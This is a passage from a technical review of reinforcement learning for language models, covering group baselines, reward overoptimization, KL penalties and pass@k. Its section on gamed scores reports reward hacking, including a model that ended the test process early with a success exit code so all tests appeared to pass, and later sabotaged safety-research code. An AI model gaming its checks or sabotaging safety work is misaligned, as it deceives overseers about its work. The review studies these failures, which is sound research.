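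The 9,000 sets drew on only 2,930 sentences, so each sentence appeared in about 12 sets on average. These overlaps put the sentences on a common scale, so the comparisons don't leave a separate constant for each prompt. Such constants arise when only responses to the same prompt are compared, and comparisons across prompts can remove them.

Reddy and colleagues trained Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on about 21,000 prompts. With groups of four responses, GRPO did better than PPO and a variant of DPO on all three bias benchmarks and on a test of factual knowledge. They argue that GRPO can learn even when all four responses are biased, because the least biased one still gets a positive advantage. That benefit comes from subtracting the mean, so RLOO would have it too.

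The reward model's errors were large compared with the differences it had to measure. Its mean squared error at the end of training was 0.006, a typical error of about 0.08, while the standard deviation of the rewards during GRPO training averaged 0.07. These two numbers don't directly give the share of noise in the advantages, because subtracting the group baseline cancels errors that are similar for all responses to a prompt. Still, GRPO improved the language model even though dividing by such a small standard deviation should magnify many errors.

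The comparison with PPO is less informative about the baseline. Reddy and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the rewards was less than half as large under GRPO as under PPO, and take this as a sign of more stable training. But a baseline is subtracted after scoring, so it doesn't directly change the spread of the rewards. That spread also falls when a policy's responses become more alike. PPO's critic improved little, as its loss fell only from 0.25 to 0.21. All methods used the same initial learning rate, and PPO might have done better with its own settings. The experiment also didn't include a version of GRPO that skips dividing by the group's standard deviation, so it can't show whether the division helped.

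### Ranks and win probabilities

Another way to use comparisons is to replace each response's score with the fraction of the other responses in its group that it beats, counting a tie as half a win. Subtracting 1/2 from each fraction gives advantages that add up to zero within the group. A softer version replaces each win or loss with the Bradley-Terry probability of winning. Both versions depend only on score differences, so the prompt's offset cancels.

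The next table compares these rewards with the two kinds of group-relative advantage. In the last group, the reward model has mistakenly given one response a score of 30.

| Rewards | Minus the mean | GRPO | Share of wins − 1/2 | Win probability − 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | 0.28, 0, −0.28, 0 |
| 1.01, 1, 0.99, 1 | 0.01, 0, −0.01, 0 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | 0.003, 0, −0.003, 0 |
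| 30, 1, 0, 1 | 22, −7, −8, −7 | 1.73, −0.55, −0.63, −0.55 | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | 0.50, −0.09, −0.32, −0.09 |

Subtracting the mean keeps the advantages small in the near-tie but lets the extreme score dominate the update. GRPO limits the extreme score's effect, since no normalized advantage in a group of $K$ can exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$, but it gives the other three responses almost the same advantage even though one is worse. Counting wins keeps the ordinary responses in order but magnifies the near-tie just as GRPO does, so only the win probability handles both cases well.

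The win probability works only if the reward model's confidence is justified. If its score differences are ten times too large, most probabilities will be close to 0 or 1, and the method will behave like counting wins. Using win probabilities also changes the goal of training to beating the policy's own other responses, so an excellent response gets hardly more reward than one that is good enough to clearly beat the rest.

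An early experiment suggests that the size of a difference can matter little when the scores are accurate. Using simulated ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues also trained on pairs of translations, with feedback that gave either the difference between the two scores or only which translation was better. On news commentary, the best improvements were 1.8 BLEU with the differences and 1.7 with only the order. Training on pairs took a tenth to a hundredth as long as training on single scores, but it gained less on news and brought no significant improvement on talks. Since a program computed the scores from reference translations, the experiment doesn't test pairs that are nearly tied and whose order is mostly due to rating error.

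A person or an AI judge can decide a contest by comparing two responses, without a reward model that gives scores. This avoids having to choose a zero and a unit. But comparing every pair takes 6 judgements for a group of four, 120 for a group of 16 and 2,016 for a group of 64, whereas a scoring model evaluates each response once.

### Prompts without reference texts

Fixed metrics need a reference text for every prompt, and live users usually rate only one response. A reward model can score several responses to the same prompt without a reference text, so a training loop can form a group of responses for any prompt.

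Böhm and colleagues used this freedom in an extractive summarizer, which selects sentences from the article. For each test article, the system trained a new policy on that article alone, using the learned reward plus a small bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences. Using ROUGE instead would have meant training on the human summary reserved for testing. Five people rated the summaries of 30 articles, and the system averaged 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two summarizers trained with ROUGE as the reward.

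The reward model was trained on 2,500 rated summaries, while the standard training set for such systems has about 287,000 articles with reference summaries. The summarizer in the other experiment, which rephrases the sentences it selects, still needed a reference to set its length, because it stopped adding sentences once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the human-written one.

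## How scores are gamed: fixed metrics, reward models and checkers

Every reward is a proxy for the real goal, such as an accurate caption, a helpful answer or a working program. Where the two differ, training can raise the reward without improving the text. Researchers call this reward hacking or gaming. Training tends to find such differences because it reinforces any sampled response that scores well, whatever the reason. Fixed metrics, reward models and automatic checkers all have errors that a policy can exploit, but developers can foresee some much better than others.

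### Captions that end in "with a"

When Rennie and colleagues trained captioning networks on CIDEr, most of the gain in score at first came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a". CIDEr-D's safeguards against gaming didn't prevent this, because the scoring left out the token that marks the end of a caption.

Suppose a human caption reads "a man on a horse with a hat". A policy that writes "a man on a horse with a" and stops earns credit for "with a" and "horse with a" without risking naming the wrong object. The problem disappeared when Rennie and colleagues counted the end token as a word, because the fragment then contained the sequence "a, end", which no human caption contains. They also had to give credit for the first end token, since captions otherwise ran on.

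A fixed metric's flaws are all in its published formula, so anyone can calculate in advance what a given text would score. Predicting which text the policy will find is harder. CIDEr-D's designers looked for ways to game the metric and still missed this one.

Overlap with reference texts is an imperfect measure of quality, and a small correction to the metric can't fix that. Rennie and colleagues also trained their simpler network on METEOR, a metric that accepts synonyms and word stems. METEOR rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5 and BLEU from 28.6 to 25.3. Training on CIDEr raised METEOR almost as much, to 25.5. Compared with that network, the one trained on METEOR scored 0.4 points higher on METEOR but about 26 points lower on CIDEr, so the extra 0.4 points probably reflect the formula more than the captions.

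### Higher ROUGE, less readable summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher used human raters to measure the damage in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained three versions of a news summarizer, one with cross-entropy, one with SCST on ROUGE-L, and one with a weighted sum of the two losses. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

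| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| SCST on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both losses | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote by far the least readable summaries. They typically had a series of short, broken sentences near the end. One summary of a motor racing story includes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the cross-entropy model's much more readable summary scored 42. As with the captions, the fragments raise the score by matching words in the reference, even though they don't form sentences. Training on ROUGE-2 instead produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

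The cross-entropy loss in the mixed version keeps the policy close to text that people write. This version lost about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 but received the best human ratings. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports a similar pattern in its experiments and suggests that a heavier weight on ROUGE-L may have lowered summary quality.

### Google's translation system

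*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a milder, less visible case of gaming. The reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences that takes the smaller of precision and recall over runs of one to four words. The researchers subtracted the mean reward of 15 translations sampled for the same sentence. This self-baseline appeared in the same year as SCST and eight years before GRPO. They also kept a small cross-entropy term in the loss.

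Reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU of single English-to-French models from 38.95 to 39.92, but slightly lowered that of English-to-German models, from 24.67 to 24.60. The researchers then combined eight French models and asked bilingual raters to score translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
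| Neural system, cross-entropy | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | | 4.82 |

The better of the first two systems scored 3.35 points higher in BLEU and 0.59 points higher in the ratings. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points gained from reinforcement learning should have raised the rating by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02. The researchers suggest that the sample was too small, that the gain in BLEU was too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU doesn't match what raters see as quality. The test doesn't show which explanation is right, or that the translations got worse. Still, the result led the researchers to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

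### From ROUGE to a learned reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared ROUGE with reward models. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on them. To test each score as an optimization target, they sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from a supervised model, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people whether they preferred it to the human-written summary. As they drew more samples, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

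The same paper shows that a fixed metric becomes less useful as a policy improves. ROUGE matched people's choice between two summaries from supervised models about 57% of the time. For summaries from a policy trained on human feedback, it matched their choice about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models still matched it 62% of the time. By then, the remaining differences between summaries were ones that word overlap doesn't measure.

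A reward model also has errors, but they can't be found by inspecting a formula, so Stiennon and colleagues looked for them with test cases. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, their larger reward model and a separate group of people each preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%. The policy trained on this reward wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, and length explained about a third of its lead in human preference.

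They also trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. Human preference first rose with the predicted score, then fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. The higher human ratings reported by Böhm and colleagues and by InstructGPT were therefore specific to a certain amount of training, and might have fallen with more.

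### The gold-model experiments

Measuring this curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this "gold" model's score as true quality. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained policies with PPO on a proxy's score alone and tracked the gold score.

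The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The gain in the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_g \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_g$ are constants fitted to each proxy, and $\beta_g$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ is a rough measure of training time.

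Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop and the gain at that point:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta_g - 1} \qquad\qquad R(d^*) = \beta_g\, d^*$$

The gain falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_g}$, about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Larger proxy reward models had nearly the same $\alpha$ but a smaller $\beta_g$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta_g$ from 1/3 to 1/4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 403 and doubles the gain there, from 2.5 to 5.0.

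Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the response with the highest proxy score without training the policy. The curve for this method was $d(\alpha - \beta_g d)$. They chose this form using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they tested the curve by fitting it at small distances and extrapolating to larger ones.

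Training the proxy on more data helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The policy with 6 billion parameters didn't overoptimize more than the one with 1.2 billion. It gained less because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps. A reward model's errors therefore grow as training moves the policy toward responses on which nobody has checked the model. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, about half of any increase in the score would be real, and quality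 would keep rising.

The experiment doesn't account for errors in the gold model, which is an imperfect copy of human judgement. If the gold model and the proxy share an error, a policy could exploit it without lowering the gold score.

### Newer evidence

The same pattern appears in methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's preferences. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fit the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not stop quality from declining. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimization can begin before the policy finishes its first pass through the training data and persists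 across methods and model sizes.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

Researchers still use the gold-model design. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measured how often three proxies agree with a gold model on 5,000 pairs of responses. Agreement was 73.6% for a small published reward model, 85.7% for a version fine-tuned on the gold model's choices, and 95.2% for a larger published model. Agreement on a fixed set of pairs can't show how a proxy will judge responses the policy learns to write later. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore repeats the measurement on the policy's current responses every 50 training steps, in experiments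 with Dr. GRPO.

### The KL penalty as a restraint

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a few responses, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The formula for the best policy under a penalty shows how much protection the penalty gives. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the initial model assigns a prompt's worst response a probability of only 2%, but the reward model scores it highest. Suppose its reward is 0.2 above that of every alternative. The best policy multiplies the response's odds by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.2$ its probability rises only to 5%. The probability passes one half when $\beta$ drops below about 0.05. The penalty works as long as the reward model's errors are small compared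 with $\beta$, but a large $\beta$ also limits real improvements.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from the initial policy, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with and without it. The proxy's score was higher with the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how much a policy has exploited a reward. In both OpenAI studies, PPO moved much farther from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ sampling did for the same reward. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, or change its behavior greatly with a small, targeted shift.

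### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

InstructGPT and RLOO subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. The two versions have different gradients. The exact gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

REINFORCE multiplies whatever is in the reward by $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so subtracting the log-ratio from the reward produces this gradient on average. GRPO instead differentiates its estimate $D = u - \log u - 1$ directly, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by that under the policy. For one token $v$ with a given text before it, the result is $(1-u)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(v)$. The first part averages to zero, which leaves

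$$-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

This is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which averages over the reference model's tokens instead of the policy's. It also leaves out how a token affects the divergence later in the response.

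The difference affects gaming. Suppose there are two possible one-token responses, and the reference model gives the gamed one a probability of 0.1%. The table shows where training ends up with $\beta = 0.1$ and no division by the standard deviation.

| Extra reward for the gamed response | Its final probability, penalty in the reward | Its final probability, penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 50% |
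| 0.5 | 13% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 96% | 90% |

When the KL penalty is in the reward, a response that has become 500 times as probable as it was under the reference model loses $0.1 \log 500$, or 0.62, which outweighs a small bonus for gaming. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, where it mainly preserves the responses that the reference model prefers and has little effect until they become rare. This prevents a complete collapse onto the gamed response but does little to stop that response from becoming more common. Real responses have many tokens, so this calculation shows only the tendency.

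In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, using the leave-one-out baseline and five samples per prompt.

| Estimate of the KL divergence | Placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | Biased | Unstable |
| $D$ | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
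| $D$ | Loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

The gradient of the log-ratio in the loss averages to zero, so this term adds noise without restraining the policy. Shah and colleagues found that configurations with an unbiased gradient produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training topic. Their reward was an exact answer check, so the experiments don't show which placement protects better against a flawed reward model.

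### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can also collect new human judgements on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did this several times. The data for their fourth reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons of summaries written by policies trained against the third one.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the predicted gain is

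$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_g \log d + \beta_g \log k)$$

At the distance where a single reward model's gain has fallen back to zero, four rounds would still give 3.8 times the best gain possible with one round. This estimate assumes that each new model has the same constants and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Refreshing the reward model also doesn't remove independent noise, which affects every new model equally.

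*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a way to refresh the reward model with fewer resources. The reward model also takes the policy's internal states as input and adapts as they change, so that the policy can't keep exploiting one fixed pattern. This addresses the shift between the reward model's training data and the policy's current responses, but new human judgements also supply information about quality that the internal states may not contain.

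### What the baseline can change

The choice of baseline barely affects what a policy learns to exploit. A valid baseline changes the variance of the gradient but not its average, so it doesn't affect the optimum, as Shah and colleagues remark.

Suppose the response with a reward of 2 in the running example is a long apology that answers nothing. Its advantage is positive with the greedy baseline, the leave-one-out baseline and the group mean, so training reinforces it in all three cases. If the greedy response is also such an apology, the greedy baseline is 2. The sampled apology then gets an advantage of 0, and the other three responses get −1, −2 and −1. Training still favors the apology because it makes the other three less probable.

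The experiments support this. Overoptimization appeared in PPO with its critic, in DPO, which has no baseline, and in best-of-$n$ sampling, which doesn't compute a gradient. A better baseline may even bring overoptimization sooner, since less noise means faster progress on the reward, whether or not the reward is right.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is an exception, because it changes the objective. With a reward model, it magnifies scoring errors when responses have nearly equal scores. With right-or-wrong rewards, it gives extra weight to rare successes. If the policy can't solve a problem legitimately, its only successes come from gaming the checker, and those responses get the extra weight.

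### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to formulas

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without using a reward model. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), says that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. Instead, the reward was the sum of the scores from two rules. One rule checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran a program against test cases, and the other checked that the reasoning was inside the required tags. With this reward, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

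*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, notes that such rule-based rewards are also called verifiable rewards, and that even random or incorrect ones can work for some Qwen models. Like BLEU and CIDEr, these rewards come from a fixed program, but a correct final answer is much closer to the actual goal than overlap with a reference.

A checker also weakens the case for a KL penalty. The penalty keeps responses close to those that a reward model can score reliably, but an answer check is as accurate for a new style of reasoning as for the old one. With a checker, the penalty could prevent the policy from learning to reason in new ways, and the reference model takes up memory. These are good reasons to omit the penalty, as many reasoning runs do. R1-Zero's training kept a very weak one, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in DeepSeekMath, and replaced the reference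 model with the current policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. The penalty could therefore slow the policy down but not limit how far it moved in total.

Without the restraint, nothing protects qualities that the checker doesn't measure. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

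### How policies game checkers

Rule-based checkers avoid the typical weaknesses of reward models, such as a preference for length or for apologies, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". But checkers have gaps of their own. An answer check ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct derivation. A test suite covers only some inputs, and a program can pass by handling just those. If the program runs in the same process as its tests, it may be able to interfere with them.

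Researchers at Anthropic studied this last kind of gaming in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). In one trick, the model's program ended the test process early with the exit code for success, so all tests appeared to pass. Models that learned such tricks during training also behaved badly outside the tasks that the checker scored, and some tried to sabotage code for safety research.

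Developers can list some of these gaps in advance and close them, as Rennie and colleagues did with the end token. The checker doesn't get worse as the policy changes, but the share of successes that are gamed can grow. If the policy can't solve a problem but uses a trick that passes the checker in 1% of its responses, about 15% of groups of 16 responses contain the trick at least once, and each of those groups reinforces it. A trick that works on many problems can spread quickly, because the same weights serve all prompts. But *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) argues that this sharing between prompts can suppress reward hacking as well as amplify it. Once every response in a group uses the trick, all advantages are zero, and that prompt no longer pushes the policy toward or away from the trick.

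### Rubrics and model judges

No program can check whether a poem is good or an explanation is clear, so DeepSeek returned to learned rewards for such tasks, with precautions. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, the developers had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order. They kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. In the final stage of R1's training, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. This limit is a form of early stopping, the protection that Gao and colleagues' curve suggests.

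When a question has a known answer that can be worded in different ways, a model can compare the response with that answer. DeepSeek-V3's training used a reward model this way. This is a narrower task than rating general quality, but the model can still accept a wrong answer that resembles the right one.

Rubrics divide a judgement into several narrower ones. *AutoRule* (2025) extracts rules from human preference data and rewards responses for following them. The paper compared one run using these rules with three baselines, each for two passes over the data, and checked whether quality declined late in training. GRPO with length control resisted reward hacking on prompts like those in training, while the rules also helped on other prompts. Separate rules make it easier to see what the policy is optimizing, but a response can follow every rule and still not be good if the rubric leaves something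 out.

*SeekJudge* (2026) directly measured how much agents gamed model judges. It trained agents based on Qwen3VL-8B to operate computer applications, using three different judges to decide whether they had completed a task. A rule-based check from the OSWorld benchmark scored the same attempts but did not affect the reward. For each judge, the table shows how much of the increase in pass rate over 75 training steps was not confirmed by the rule-based check, averaged over three applications.

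| Judge | Unconfirmed increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 25.0 |
| SeekJudge | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 2.9 |

OS-Themis was also much stricter than the rules, with a pass rate 17 points lower at the start and 14 points lower at the end. Its pass rate rose by only 7.9 points, and more than a third of that increase was unconfirmed. The comparison assumes the rule-based check is correct, so it can't detect tricks that fool both the judge and the rules. It also requires tasks that a program can check, whereas developers most need judges for tasks without such a check.

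## Does the training add ability or concentrate probability?

Even when a reward is accurate and the policy doesn't game it, a higher score has two possible explanations. Training may concentrate probability on good responses that the starting model already produced fairly often, or it may teach the model to produce good responses that it almost never produced before. Researchers argued about this for translation models around 2020 and have argued about it for reasoning models since 2025.

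A language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so we have to define "out of reach" by a number of attempts, such as 1,000 per prompt. If training only concentrates probability, the starting model's 1,000 attempts should include a correct response to almost every prompt that the trained model solves. If training adds ability, the trained model should reliably solve some prompts on which all 1,000 attempts fail.

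### Why sampling from the policy favors concentration

SCST, ReMax, RLOO and GRPO train on responses sampled from the policy, so a good response can earn a reward only if the policy produces it. Suppose a prompt has one right response with a reward of 1 and one wrong response with a reward of 0, and a single weight sets the probability $p$ of the right one, as in the earlier two-response example. The expected gradient is $p(1-p)$, and a small step along it raises $p$ in proportion to $p^2(1-p)^2$. Adding up these steps gives the training time until the right response reaches a probability of 50%.

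| Starting probability | Chance that a group of 16 contains the right response | Training time, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1 |
| 1% | 15% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 76 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 75,000 |

A response that comes up once in ten attempts soon dominates, while one that comes up once in a million stays that rare for any realistic amount of training.

The calculation treats each prompt separately, which is too pessimistic for a language model. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the policy gets each step right half of the time, so the whole solution has a probability of about 0.1%. If training on shorter problems that use the same steps raises each step to 90%, the probability of the long solution rises to about 35%, even if the policy never sampled it during training. A policy can therefore be very unlikely to produce a solution even when every step in it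 is common, which makes it harder to distinguish added ability from concentrated probability.

### The dispute over translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued that reinforcement learning improved translation mainly by making the model's distributions more peaked. A peaked distribution has most of its probability on a few tokens, so it has low entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread.

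They began with a simulated choice of one token from a vocabulary of 30,715, using starting probabilities from a pretrained translation model. The target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens most probable at the start earned 1, and the rest earned 0. REINFORCE made the target the most probable token within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number they estimated for a real training run. In about half of the cases where their actual translation model didn't rank the target first, the target was in fourth place or lower.

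They also ran the simulation with a constant reward of 1. The expected gradient is then zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, yet one step lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. This can happen, for example, when a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. On average, nine out of ten draws move the weight by 0.1 toward the likely token, and the tenth moves it by 0.9 the other way. These updates average to zero, but a model that samples only a few times in each context will usually get only the small updates toward the likely token.

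Finally, they trained a German-to-English model with BLEU as the reward. The average entropy of its next-token probabilities fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. With a constant reward, the score rose to 30.72, so the BLEU reward seemed to have contributed nothing.

The constant-reward result can't occur with a self-baseline. If every response earns a reward of 1, the baseline is also 1, whether it comes from the greedy response, the other samples or the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant that brought the expected reward to zero, their translation model stopped learning. They took this as another sign that the gains came from peakedness. It also suggests that the model could learn little from the reward because it had already trained on the same kind of text.

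Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested that possibility in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They used BLEU rewards to train two models on IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks. One model had been pretrained on IWSLT14 and the other on a different collection, WMT15. They also varied the sampling temperature. A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly across tokens, and one below 1 favors likely tokens. The scores in the table are averages of three runs, decoded with beam search.

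| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in the top token's probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | 0% |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| The same, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 | 79% |
| The same, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 | 95% |
| Reward rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
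| Running average as baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

No method gained much in the same domain. In the new domain, the constant reward produced the most peaked distributions but no improvement, so peakedness alone can't explain the gains from informative rewards. Those rewards raised scores by up to 6.7 points, about three quarters of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on reference translations, which reached 29.38. Among the runs with an informative reward, however, the better ones were mostly also more peaked, as one would expect if training moves probability toward good translations.

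Exploration mattered more in the new domain, but sampling less widely, at a lower temperature, helped there. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that the model was less familiar with the new text, so its unlikely tokens were often bad. On same-domain text, a higher temperature moved more target tokens out of the lowest ranks, contrary to the concern that low-ranked tokens could never rise.

Minimum risk training, the best method in the table, is close to the group baseline. It samples $K$ translations, gives each a weight $Q_i$ proportional to its probability raised to a power $\alpha$, and maximizes the weighted average reward. Rearranging the gradient that Choshen and colleagues derive gives

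$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{K} Q_i \Big(r_i - \sum_{j=1}^{K} Q_j r_j\Big) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

In minimum risk training, the baseline is a weighted mean of the group's rewards. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the weights become equal and the gradient becomes that of GRPO without its two divisions, apart from a constant factor. Choshen and colleagues proved that minimum risk training doesn't maximize the expected reward. In their example, with two samples and $\alpha = 1$, it settles at a parameter value of 0.295, while the best value is 0.25. This bias comes from the unequal weights, so it disappears as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

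### How sure the captioning networks became

Rennie and colleagues tracked the entropy of word probabilities during SCST training, and their sample captions show how far probability can concentrate. For one photograph, the top caption from an ensemble of four attention networks was "a white bird flying over a body of water" both before and after SCST. Its average log-probability per word rose from −0.455 to −0.025, so a typical word's probability rose from 63% to 98%. The probability of the whole nine-word caption rose from under 2% to about 80%.

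Another photograph showed a boat in an unusual place. Before SCST, none of the ensemble's five best captions mentioned a boat, and afterwards the top caption did. Five captions are too few to show that the ensemble could not have produced a correct one before SCST. Rennie and colleagues also ended cross-entropy training early for one type of network, so that it would explore more when reinforcement learning began.

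### Pass@k

Research on reasoning models measures reach with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the problem contributes $1-(1-p)^k$. To reduce noise, researchers usually draw more than $k$ responses. With $c$ correct ones among $n$, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

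Accuracy on one try can rise while coverage at large $k$ falls. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The starting model solves A in 30% of attempts and B in 2%, and after training the rates are 80% and 0.1%.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 64% | 99.7% |
| After training | 40% | 51% | 61% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer. The starting model is better for someone who can check 256 answers.

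Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions scored higher at $k=1$, but the starting models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher at $k = 128$. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

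Lower entropy explains only part of the loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, which improved coverage slightly but didn't close the gap with the starting model. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

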